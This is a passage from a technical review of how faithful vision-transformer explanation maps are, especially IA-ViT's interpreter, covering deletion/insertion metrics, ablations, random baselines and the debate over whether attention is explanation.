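| Robust model, reversed map | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.695 |
| Sensitive model, correct map | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Sensitive model, reversed map | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.450 |

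The same correct map gets 0.550 on one model and 0.300 on the other. The reversed map on the sensitive model even scores better than the correct map on the robust model. Within each model, the correct map scores better than the reversed one, so the test works for comparing maps on the same model.

The gap between the insertion and deletion scores works better here. The insertion score of a map is the deletion score of its reverse, so the correct map has a gap of 0.145 on the robust model and 0.150 on the sensitive one. But the gap also depends on the model. If a model relied equally on every patch, every map would have a gap of zero, even a perfectly faithful one. The gap can be much larger for a model that relies on a few patches.

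### IA-ViT's results

In the first version of the paper, IA-ViT beat two post hoc methods, attention rollout and AttGrads. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the blocks into one map, while AttGrads uses the gradients of the attention weights. The revised version adds the raw attention weights of the first block and AGCAM, which combines gradients with attention weights. AGCAM is the best method to compare IA-ViT with because it is the strongest of the four competitors on every dataset and both scores.

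| | CIFAR10 | STL10 | Dog&Cat | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, AGCAM on a plain ViT | 0.2841 | 0.3659 | 0.6158 | 0.6514 |
| Deletion, interpreter of IA-ViT | 0.2479 | 0.3254 | 0.6232 | 0.5977 |
| Insertion, AGCAM on a plain ViT | 0.6533 | 0.6124 | 0.8741 | 0.8367 |
| Insertion, interpreter of IA-ViT | 0.7082 | 0.6436 | 0.8783 | 0.8719 |
| Gap, AGCAM on a plain ViT | 0.3692 | 0.2465 | 0.2583 | 0.1853 |
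| Gap, interpreter of IA-ViT | 0.4603 | 0.3182 | 0.2551 | 0.2742 |

The gaps were calculated by subtraction from the published scores. IA-ViT leads in seven of the eight deletion and insertion comparisons. The exception is deletion on Dog&Cat, where AGCAM also has a slightly larger gap. This seems inconsistent with the claim by Qiang and colleagues that their maps have the better gap on all tasks. But the two gaps on Dog&Cat differ by only 0.0032, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the result is best treated as a tie.

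The apparent size of IA-ViT's lead depends heavily on which methods it is compared with. In the first version, the best competing gap on Dog&Cat was rollout's 0.1537, well below IA-ViT's 0.2551, and one stronger competitor was enough to close the difference. AttGrads was particularly weak, with gaps of 0.0567 on Dog&Cat and 0.0587 on CelebA, so its rankings were barely better than the same rankings reversed.

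The scores also can't be compared across datasets. For all five methods, deletion scores lie between about 0.25 and 0.41 on the ten-class datasets and between about 0.60 and 0.75 on the two-class ones. This is probably because a model with no evidence left still has to divide its probability among the classes, which gives each class about 0.5 when there are two and 0.1 when there are ten.

The main problem is that the table compares two models as well as several kinds of map. Qiang and colleagues test the interpreter's maps on IA-ViT, but they compute the competing maps for a plain ViT and test them on that ViT. IA-ViT's extra losses change the shared extractor. If they make the predictor rely on fewer patches, its probability will fall faster under almost any sensible map, and IA-ViT will get better scores even if its interpreter is no better than AGCAM.

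The gaps are larger by 0.07 to 0.09 on CIFAR10, STL10 and CelebA, which is better evidence than the raw scores but has the same alternative explanation. The paper's ablation also changes the model, because each version of IA-ViT it tests is trained without one of the losses.

The paper also does not state whether the tests track the predictor's class probability or the interpreter's, an ambiguity that arises only in models with two sets of class scores. If they track the interpreter's, a good score shows that the interpreter's attention fits the interpreter's output, but the predictor might still depend on something else. To test whether the map explains the classification, the tests must track the predictor's probability.

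### How much the model and the metric matter

Two benchmarks from 2026 give an idea of how much the choice of model, paint and metric can change a comparison. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four classifiers on wafer maps, which show the working and defective chips on a silicon disc, and paired each with an explanation method that suited its structure. A small vision transformer with attention rollout had a deletion score of 0.211. The other three, two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer, used Grad-CAM and scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

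On its own, this comparison has the same flaw as the one for IA-ViT, because both the model and the explanation method change. As a control, Jia and colleagues also applied a single method, RISE, to all four classifiers. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives high scores to the pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. It needs only the model's output, so it works the same way on every architecture. With RISE, all four classifiers had deletion scores of about 0.1. The classifiers therefore responded similarly to removal when the ranking was good, so most of the original difference must come from the explanation methods.

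RISE also beat every method that uses the model's internals. This result calls for some caution because RISE makes its maps by covering pixels and recording the probability, which is nearly what the deletion test does. Even so, it casts some doubt on the assumption that access to the model's own attention makes a map more faithful.

Jia and colleagues then blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, and the ranking of the classifiers reversed. They conclude that a faithfulness score belongs to a combination of model, explanation method and kind of removal, not to the heatmap method alone. For IA-ViT, an average over black and blurred pixels could therefore hide two opposite results.

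Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained models, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total attribution score with the drop in the model's output. It hardly distinguished the methods, and the settings may be part of the reason. Each removal covered 224 features, which is less than half a percent of the image if a feature is a pixel, and the test used only 20 removals per image. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies to this configuration. *HiLRP*, which shares most of its authors with the benchmark, attributes the same weakness to the models' robustness to masking.

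Nishankar and colleagues' clearest evidence on rankings comes from the Pointing Game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. This tests where maps point and is only weak evidence about faithfulness. They ranked the explanation methods by this score on each model and correlated the rankings between models. The average correlation was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and random ones 0. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on a convolutional network and 0.93 on ViT-B/16, but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a different kind of attention. A randomly placed point scored 0.61.

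Even for one model, the result depends on the measure. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on the Swin transformer in the Pointing Game, but only 0.51 when Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline. Under this stricter measure, a gradient method called VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. Attention rollout's maps for ViT-B/16 were by far the most stable under small changes to the image, but they pointed to the object in only 64% of cases, close to chance. A map can be stable simply because it depends little on the image.

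### Comparison with random maps

*HiLRP* gives an extreme example of how localisation scores can mislead without a baseline. A map with a fixed bright spot in the middle, the same for every image, contains no information about the image or the model. Yet it reaches the top of the Pointing Game's range on datasets with large, centred objects, and it beats most real attribution methods on another localisation measure.

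Faithfulness scores need the same kind of comparison. Wu and colleagues found that existing metrics struggled to distinguish advanced explanation methods from random scores. They propose SaCo as the remedy, so their assessment of the older metrics is not neutral. Attention-based maps scored markedly higher on SaCo when they used gradients and combined several layers. IA-ViT's maps use a single attention layer and no gradients, which is a reason to score them with SaCo, though Wu and colleagues tested post hoc explanations, not a trained interpreter.

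For built-in explanations, a small study from 2023 made the point most directly. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested graph neural networks, which classify structures of linked nodes such as molecules. Self-explaining versions output a class and a subgraph that is meant to contain the reasons for it. To test an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ of a graph $G$, the study compares the class probabilities for the whole graph with those for the explanation alone:

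$$\mathrm{Unf} = 1 - \exp\left(-\mathrm{KL}\left(p(Y \mid G)\,\|\,p(Y \mid \mathcal{E})\right)\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. The result, called unfaithfulness, is zero if they are identical. Christiansen and colleagues then repeated the test with random subgraphs of the same size.

One model, ProtGNN, had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00 on a dataset of chemical compounds, but so did random subgraphs. Another, GISST, had 0.22 on a second chemical dataset, where random subgraphs had a better score of 0.15. Random subgraphs did at least as well as the models' explanations by this measure in five of the 14 usable combinations of model and dataset.

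One test used synthetic graphs whose class depends only on whether they contain a "house" shape or a ring of five nodes. The model PIGNN+P classified all of the test graphs correctly. Removing the subgraphs it gave as explanations changed the correctness of its predictions in about 1% of cases, compared with 50% for random subgraphs. The model evidently used something that its explanations left out.

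Christiansen and colleagues suggest a cause in models that compare the input with learned prototypes. The explanation may be faithful to the prototypes, but translating them back into nodes and edges is inexact. Translating a vision transformer's tokens back into patches is similarly difficult. The study was preliminary and used four small datasets. It also tested graphs rather than images, so it provides no direct evidence about IA-ViT. However, it shows that a built-in explanation can get an excellent score even when a random explanation would score just as well.

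### A sound test

A sound test of IA-ViT's maps would use one trained IA-ViT, unchanged. It would track the predictor's probability for the class the predictor chose, and compare the interpreter's map with maps that other methods produce for the same model. AGCAM and attention rollout should both run on it with little trouble, because the extractor and predictor still form a standard vision transformer that classifies from the class token. If AGCAM's maps scored as well as the interpreter's, the training might have made the model easier to explain, but the interpreter would have added little.

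The comparison should include random maps and a fixed spot in the centre, since maps that highlight the centre tend to score well on photographs of single objects. A fair random map should remove whole patches in clumps about as large as the regions an interpreter tends to highlight, because removing scattered pixels damages an image differently from removing compact regions.

It should also use several kinds of removal, such as black pixels, blurred pixels and omitted tokens, and report each separately. If the interpreter's map beats the others under all of them, that is probably not because the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. If the ranking changes with the kind of removal, as it did for the wafer maps, the test cannot rank the methods. None of this requires training another model.

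## What agreement between interpreter and predictor shows

Qiang and colleagues train IA-ViT's interpreter to give the same class probabilities as its predictor, and infer from this match that the interpreter's map shows what the predictor relied on. This assumes that two networks with the same outputs depend on the same parts of the image, which need not be true.

### Two patches with the same cue

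Imagine a scanner that stamps a small mark in two places on every image from one hospital ward, in patch A at the top left and patch B at the bottom right. Nearly all patients in that ward have a certain disease. Every image in the dataset has both marks or neither. The predictor gives the disease a probability of 0.95 if patch A contains the mark and 0.05 if it doesn't, whatever is in patch B. The interpreter does the same with patch B, whatever is in patch A.

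The interpreter and predictor give identical outputs on every image from this scanner, so agreement is 100% and the distillation loss is as low as it can be for this predictor. The interpreter's map highlights patch B, which correctly explains the interpreter's output but is completely wrong as an explanation of the predictor's.

| Probability of the disease | Predictor | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
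| Both marks visible | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Patch B covered | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Patch A covered | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Covering the highlighted patch doesn't change the classification, while covering patch A, which the map leaves dark, reverses it. A loss on the outputs can't detect this, because no training image contains one mark without the other. More images from the same scanner wouldn't help either.

The cues don't always have to appear together. If 2% of the images had only one mark, the interpreter and predictor would still agree on the other 98%. Ordinary photographs contain many pairs of cues that usually appear together, like the hull and the water, and a classifier may use either or both.

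Agreement is more informative on altered images. If the predictor and the interpreter gave the same output for every version of an image with some patches covered, covering any patch would change both outputs by the same amount. Every score based on removing patches, such as a Shapley value, would then be the same for both. An image with 196 patches has $2^{196}$ such versions, so a tester could only sample them, but in the scanner example two are enough. Even full agreement would show only that the two parts depend on the same patches. The map would still have to be faithful to the interpreter's own output, and whether it is depends on what the interpreter's attention weights show.

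### Equal accuracy and agreement on each image

Qiang and colleagues don't report how often the two parts agree, only how accurate each is. This is weaker evidence, but it does set limits. If the predictor is wrong on a share $e_f$ of the test images and the interpreter on a share $e_g$, the share $D$ on which they disagree satisfies

$$|e_f - e_g| \le D \le e_f + e_g$$

because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. On CelebA the error rates are 3.84% and 3.91%, so the two parts disagree on somewhere between 0.07% and 7.75% of the images.

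Two accurate classifiers agree on most images even if they rely on different features. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often the interpreter repeats the predictor's mistakes, the cases where people are most likely to want an explanation. On CelebA, the accuracies are consistent with the interpreter repeating nearly all of these mistakes or none of them. If it repeats none, the explanation map for each mistake comes from a part of the model that classified the image correctly.

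FLINT, the design from which this kind of training comes, shows how much the two measures can differ. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* defines the task as finding a predictor $f$ and an interpreter $g$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred}(f) + \mathcal{L}_{int}(f, g)$$

where the first loss measures prediction errors and the second measures how well $g$ interprets $f$. IA-ViT follows the same scheme. FLINT's interpreter takes its input from hidden layers of a convolutional network and computes a few dozen learned "attributes", such as one that responds to wheels. A linear classifier turns the attributes into class scores, and the explanation lists those that contributed most.

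The paper reports the share of images to which the predictor and interpreter assign the same class. It calls this "fidelity", although the term suggests more than agreement.

| All figures in % | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of FLINT's predictor | 98.9 | 90.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Accuracy of FLINT's interpreter | 98.3 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Images on which they agree | 98.7 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 |

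On QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, the accuracies of the interpreter and predictor differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but their top classes differ on 9.2% of the images. Agreement falls further with more classes, to 85.2% on the 100 classes of CIFAR100 and 80.0% on photographs of 200 bird species. The paper presents this disagreement as tolerable if the predicted class is still among the interpreter's top few, and on the birds it is in the top five 96.7% of the time.

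The disagreements are not random. On 141 of the QuickDraw test images, or 0.7%, the predictor was right but its class was not among the interpreter's top three. Some of these sketches hardly resemble their class. The predictor correctly classified three odd-looking apples that the interpreter got wrong, so it must have used something that the interpreter failed to reproduce. The paper suggests using disagreement as a warning that a prediction may be unreliable. Disagreement is at least a good warning about the explanation, since an interpreter that chooses another class is not reproducing the predictor's computation for that image. Agreement does not give comparable assurance that the interpreter is reproducing that computation.

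Raising agreement can even make the explanation worse. When the FLINT interpreter for QuickDraw took its input from the 9th convolutional layer, agreement was 78.0%, compared with 85.6% from the 13th and 96.0% from the 16th. The predictor's output is easy to match from late layers because they have nearly computed it. But the paper avoids the output of the last block because the attributes learned from it were trivial. Each image activated a single attribute, and each attribute was tied to one class. Such an interpreter can match the predictor very well, but its explanation amounts to "boat, because the boat attribute is active". IA-ViT's interpreter also takes its input from the end of the extractor, where the output is easiest to match.

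### IA-ViT's ablation

An ablation removes one component at a time to see what it contributes. Qiang and colleagues trained IA-ViT once without the distillation loss and once without the attention loss. This happened to produce one interpreter that doesn't match the predictor's output and one that matches it very closely. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| | Predictor accuracy (%) | Interpreter accuracy (%) | Deletion | Insertion | Gap |
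|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog&Cat, all losses | 98.82 | 97.76 | 0.6232 | 0.8783 | 0.255 |
| Dog&Cat, no distillation | 99.04 | 49.40 | 0.7085 | 0.8374 | 0.129 |
| Dog&Cat, no attention loss | 99.60 | 99.62 | 0.7264 | 0.8397 | 0.113 |
| CelebA, all losses | 96.16 | 96.09 | 0.5977 | 0.8719 | 0.274 |
| CelebA, no distillation | 95.65 | 49.69 | 0.6642 | 0.8134 | 0.149 |
| CelebA, no attention loss | 97.07 | 97.04 | 0.6672 | 0.8216 | 0.154 |

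Without distillation, nothing trains the interpreter's classification head, because the classification loss applies only to the predictor and the attention loss only to attention weights. The interpreter is therefore only as accurate as a coin toss. Qiang and colleagues conclude that an interpreter that can't imitate the predictor can't produce meaningful explanations.

The version without the attention loss makes that conclusion doubtful. Its interpreter is as accurate as the predictor and imitates it almost perfectly, yet its maps score about the same as those of the interpreter that guesses, which doesn't imitate the predictor at all. Its gap is 0.113 on Dog&Cat, compared with 0.129 for the guessing interpreter, and 0.154 on CelebA, compared with 0.149.

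On Dog&Cat, the error rates imply that the two parts agree on at least 99.22% of the images without the attention loss and on at most 98.94% with all losses. Removing the attention loss therefore raised agreement while the gap fell by more than half, the opposite of what one would expect from the premise.

Adding distillation to the attention loss still roughly doubles the gap on both datasets, so the two losses seem to work mainly in combination. Qiang and colleagues don't report a version with neither loss, whose interpreter would have random weights. If its gap were also about 0.12, neither loss would achieve anything alone, whereas a gap near zero would mean that each does.

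The ablation also suggests that the deletion and insertion tests track the predictor's class probability, as they should, rather than the interpreter's. An interpreter with an untrained head would probably give much the same probabilities whatever the tester covered, so its deletion and insertion scores would be close. Without distillation, the scores on Dog&Cat are 0.71 for deletion and 0.84 for insertion.

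The main limitation is that each row for a dataset comes from a different model. Adding the attention loss to distillation lowers the predictor's accuracy from 99.60% to 98.82% on Dog&Cat and from 97.07% to 96.16% on CelebA, so it evidently changes the predictor as well as the interpreter. The large gap with all losses may therefore reflect a predictor that is easier to explain, and the two similar gaps may come from maps of different quality on models that differ in sensitivity. Differences as small as 0.005 or 0.016 also mean little without figures for the variation between training runs.

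Running one post hoc method on all three versions would show how much of the difference comes from the predictor. A cleaner experiment would freeze a trained extractor and predictor, train several interpreters on them with different losses, and test all the maps on that model. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* also trains interpreters for fixed classifiers, so FLINT can already work this way. Until someone does this for IA-ViT, the ablation is only suggestive evidence against the premise.

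### Why a shared extractor might help

A defender of IA-ViT could object that the scanner example treats the predictor and the interpreter as unrelated networks. In IA-ViT they share a twelve-block extractor, and the predictor's loss shapes what it computes. If the predictor doesn't use the mark in patch B, training puts little pressure on the extractor to preserve it, and the interpreter may find only the evidence that the predictor also uses. Sharing most of their computation should therefore make the two likely to rely on the same evidence.

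A shared extractor probably does narrow the possibilities, but it doesn't exclude the counterexample. Each block adds its results to a token and keeps what was there, so the token of patch B can easily carry its mark through all twelve blocks. The distillation loss even rewards the extractor for preserving the mark, because the mark helps the interpreter match the predictor. Experiments would have to show how often the interpreter and the predictor use different evidence.

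Yoshikawa and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what agreement between interpreter and predictor shows, from a model whose two outputs share even more than IA-ViT's. They use a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that cuts each image into 49 patches. The same linear head turns the class token into class scores and the patch tokens into patch scores. Its weights are fixed and come from the class names in phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

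Using separate heads for classification and explanation was no better overall than using a single head for both. The single head had an accuracy of 90.9%, against 90.1% for separate heads with the same balance of losses, and its maps matched the target maps slightly better. The advantage seems to come from keeping the head fixed, because two heads that start identical and stay fixed are mathematically the same as one.

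Yoshikawa and colleagues tested whether the two outputs share their computation by estimating how much each of the 144 attention heads matters to each output. They multiplied a head's output by the gradient of the classification loss, which approximates how much that loss would change if the head's output were zero. They averaged the size of this estimate over tokens and 256 images, did the same for the explanation loss, and correlated the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter to both outputs in the same proportions.

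Across ten datasets, the correlation averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.75. It was between 0.90 and 0.98 in each of the first six blocks but fell to 0.43 by the last block. In a larger version of CLIP, the overall average was 0.90, though the target maps there came from Grad-CAM, which uses classification gradients and so may have raised the overlap. The two outputs thus share most of their early computation and become specialised in the last layers.

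This is weaker support for the defence of IA-ViT than it first appears. Yoshikawa and colleagues also measured the overlap in models that they had fine-tuned only to classify, before any training on explanations. It averaged 0.54, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.49 measured after that training. Yet the patch scores of the classification-only models were useless as explanations. Their rank correlation with the target maps was about −0.15, where zero would mean no relation. Their top patch matched the target's in 0.9% of cases, compared with about 2% for a patch picked at random from the 49.

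The overlap was therefore about the same whether the explanations were poor or good. That isn't so surprising, since both outputs pass through the same blocks, and one attention head can carry information about many patches. In the scanner example, the same heads could transmit both marks. The measure shows which network components matter to an output, but not which parts of the image do.

### A classifier that must use the digit

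One experiment by Yoshikawa and colleagues comes close to having a known correct explanation. They placed a handwritten digit and an item of clothing at random positions on the same canvas, then fine-tuned one model to classify the digit and another to classify the clothing. The clothing doesn't help distinguish a 3 from an 8, so a model that classifies the digits accurately must use the digit.

The digit model classified 99.25% of the test images correctly. But when it had no training on explanations, only 1.0% of the five highest-scoring patches in each image lay on the digit, which covered 15.2% of the canvas. The clothing model's top patches lay on the clothing in 4.6% of cases and on the digit in 65.8%. The patch scores came from the same extractor and head as these accurate classifications, yet the top patches rarely lay on the object being classified.

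These patch scores were not trained to match anything, so this is not a direct test of IA-ViT, whose interpreter learns from the predictor's outputs. But it does show that a shared extractor alone does not guarantee a faithful map.

Yoshikawa and colleagues improve such models' explanations by adding an "explainability vector" to their parameters. To compute it, they fine-tune CLIP twice on ImageNet, once for classification only and once for both classification and explanation, and subtract the first model's parameters from the second's. Adding 0.7 times this vector to a model fine-tuned for another task, such as recognising traffic signs, lets it produce usable explanation maps without training on explanations for that task. Average accuracy over ten datasets fell only from 89.0% to 88.6%.

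With the vector added, 56.8% of the digit model's top patches were on the digit, and 91.6% of the clothing model's were on the clothing. This is a large improvement, but 42.5% of the digit model's top patches were still on the clothing, which contains no information about the digit.

The vector's effect comes mainly from the later layers. Adding only its values for the last six blocks produced 84% of the improvement in rank correlation, while adding only those for the first six produced none. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The patch scores therefore became useful explanations mostly through a change to the layers where the two outputs begin to diverge, rather than to the early layers they share.

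### Testing the maps on their own model

Yoshikawa and colleagues also tested whether the patches highlighted by these models affect the models' own predictions. Their test avoids the main flaw in IA-ViT's comparison because it uses the same model for every map and scores each map by tracking the probability of the class that model predicts. For each of ten datasets, they drew 500 test images and kept those the model classified correctly, which left 338 to 492 images per dataset. They compared the model's built-in maps with random maps and with SHAP maps computed from 500 perturbed copies of each image.

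The evaluation covered ten datasets and used four measures: deletion, insertion, the average drop in probability after masking the top 10 to 50% of patches, and the same drop for the bottom patches. Across the 40 comparisons, the built-in maps matched or beat SHAP in 36 and beat random maps in all 40. On STL10, for example, the insertion score was 0.743 for the built-in maps, 0.658 for SHAP and 0.555 for random maps. All four losses to SHAP were on textures or on satellite and aerial images, where the evidence for a class is often spread over the whole image.

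This is considerably better evidence of faithfulness than there is for IA-ViT. The comparison with random maps is more convincing than the one with SHAP, because SHAP with 500 perturbations is a noisy reference. Two independent SHAP runs on the same model had an average overlap of only 0.211 between their top ten patches, where 1 would mean identical sets. The published scores also include SHAP maps computed for a different model, the classifier before the explainability vector was added. These beat the tested model's own SHAP maps in 22 of the 40 comparisons. The two models are closely related and may rely on similar patches, but a reference that often loses to another model's maps is not very hard to beat. The test also used only one kind of masking and included no misclassified images.

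The training method alone doesn't guarantee good results on this test, because the user chooses the maps that the model learns to produce. Yoshikawa and colleagues used SHAP maps of a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet, which show how that classifier's output changed when parts of the image were missing, but they note that human annotators could also supply the targets. If annotators marked the hull in every photograph of a boat, the model would learn to highlight hulls, and it could match its targets perfectly while the class token still relied on the water.

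Matching the targets is therefore different from being faithful, and Yoshikawa and colleagues measure the two separately. They also found that a good match may depend little on the content of the individual targets. When they shuffled the ImageNet maps so that each image was paired with another image's map, the resulting vector still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. Much of what the model learned was apparently a general pattern of where important patches tend to be and what they look like.

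Their patch scores were trained on the measured effect of removing parts of the image, with no loss that makes the scores reproduce the class prediction. A built-in explanation can therefore do well on faithfulness tests without the kind of output matching IA-ViT relies on. An IA-ViT interpreter could learn from the same kind of data, taken from its own predictor. In the scanner example, those data would show that patch A is the important one.

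## Whether attention weights show what mattered

Even if IA-ViT's interpreter and predictor depended on the same patches, the interpreter's map could be wrong, because its attention weights may not show which patches its own output depended on. Attention weights are easy to mistake for measures of importance because each patch has one, and they are positive and sum to one.

### A weight multiplies a value

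A patch's contribution to a token's update is its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, and a map of the weights leaves out the value vector.

In this invented example, an attention layer has two patches, hull and water, and each patch's value vector has two numbers. The score for "boat" is the first number of the layer's output. The score for "dock" is three times the first number minus four times the second.

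| | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Effect on "boat" | Effect on "dock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.09, 0.18) | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| Water | 0.1 | (4, 3) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.40 | 0 |

The hull has nine times the attention weight of the water, but the water raises the "boat" score more than four times as much. For "dock", the hull lowers the score and the water has no effect, because the score does not depend on the direction of the water's value vector. The attention map is the same for both classes.

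Values can also cancel each other. If two patches have weights of 0.45 each and exactly opposite values, their contributions sum to zero, and a third patch with a weight of 0.1 determines the whole update.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) describes this problem in language models. In BERT, a transformer for text, the tokens that merely separate sentences tend to receive very large weights, yet changing those weights doesn't affect the model's predictions of missing words. The paper attributes this to the tokens' tiny vectors, which contribute almost nothing even when their weights are large. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) raises a similar objection to attention maps for vision transformers, because the maps ignore how the layer changes the length and direction of each token's vector.

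IA-ViT's interpreter adds a further complication. Qiang and colleagues write that the 196 tokens from its attention layer go directly to the classification head without being aggregated. If the head is linear and has separate weights $w_{c,i}$ for each class $c$ and token $i$, the class score is, apart from constants and any skip connection around the attention layer,

$$s_c = \sum_i w_{c,i} \cdot \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j = \sum_j \Big( \sum_i A_{ij}\; w_{c,i} \cdot v_j \Big)$$

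where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$, and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. The expression in brackets is the contribution of token $j$ to the score. A map that averages the attention each token receives uses only the $A_{ij}$, so it misses both the value and the head. With a linear head, it would be easy to compute the exact contributions instead. With the two-layer head in the paper's experimental section, no such exact split is available.

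### The debate over text models

Language researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. These models resemble IA-ViT's interpreter more than a whole vision transformer does, because they have one set of attention weights, applied to vectors that already contain information about the surrounding input.

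Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first claim, they compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output when they removed each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for removal. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was between 0.05 and 0.14.

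When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect the BiLSTM weakens the correlation because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a weight on the vector is no longer a weight on the word. The twelve blocks of a vision transformer also mix information between tokens, so IA-ViT may have the same problem. Gradients and word removal agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, though Jain and Wallace don't treat either measure as the truth.

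For the second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the model's highest weight was on "waste", but an alternative set of weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes. A few words in these records reveal the diagnosis, and moving the weights away from those words did change the prediction.

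Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, but the search set them directly, one text at a time, so it didn't show that any model would produce such weights. They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. A typical film review has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same total.

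Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. In the simplest, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On film reviews it fell from 0.902 to 0.879, and on the diabetes records from 0.775 to 0.706. They conclude that a task on which uniform weights do just as well is useless for deciding whether attention explains anything.

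Another test used the BiLSTM's weights in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this model had an F1 score of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with uniform weights. The weights evidently identify informative words. But like ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, this test measures what is useful to a new model, and the original model may have relied on something else.

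In the most important test for IA-ViT, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model adversarially, to reproduce the first model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, the second model had an F1 score of 0.906, and its predicted probabilities differed from the first model's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, where the maximum is about 0.69. The alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the simpler model did much worse when guided by adversarial weights, with an F1 score of 0.700 against 0.905 with the original weights. Still, a trained model could make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention.

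Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that their result should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful account of a prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train the same kind of adversary to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The freedom to change the weights may therefore be greatest in classification, the task IA-ViT performs.

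The adversary's training resembles IA-ViT's distillation, since both train one model to match another's class probabilities. Matching probabilities alone leaves the attention weights largely undetermined, so IA-ViT depends on a separate attention loss to determine them. Qiang and colleagues don't report the uniform-weights test, which would also be informative here. The patch tokens already contain much of the information about the class, so an interpreter with uniform attention might be nearly as accurate as the published one. If it were, the learned weights would explain little of the interpreter's output.

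### Attention maps for vision transformers

Jia and colleagues make a reasonable case for using attention to explain vision transformers. They argue that attention rollout is closer to the model's actual computation than gradient methods are, because the attention weights control how information from the patches reaches the class token. However, this argument supports using the extractor's attention and not the interpreter's, because the interpreter's attention layer isn't on the route from the image to the predictor's output.

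The most relevant measurements come from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, in which Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared explanation maps for one trained vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches by excluding them from the attention computation instead of painting over them. One map was the class token's attention in the last layer, the same quantity that IA-ViT's interpreter learns to imitate.

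| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over the classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

On deletion, last-layer attention clearly beats the random map, and its score is about 60% of the way from the random map's to Grad-CAM's. On insertion, it beats the random map by so little that the confidence intervals overlap. So these attention maps contain information about what the model used, but much less than the best map available.

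Part of the reason is that attention maps aren't specific to a class. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, and when Poolpol and colleagues averaged these maps over the classes, Grad-CAM did worse than attention. They don't claim that averaging is the best way to remove the class information, and it hurt other gradient methods less. IA-ViT's maps aren't class-specific either. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the interpreter produces the same map whichever animal the predictor names.

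The study tested one model, with an accuracy of 57%, on 116 scans, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The results also depended on how the researchers removed patches. When they replaced patches with extreme dark values, random maps scored 0.355 on deletion, almost the same as the best method's 0.346.

Attention may be less informative in other models. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) warns that a few outlier tokens dominate the attention maps of several modern vision transformers and obscure the meaningful parts of the image. It recommends treating such maps as qualitative visualisations.

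Combining the layers doesn't reliably solve the problem. Attention rollout starts from the identity matrix $I$ and updates the accumulated map at each layer $L$ by

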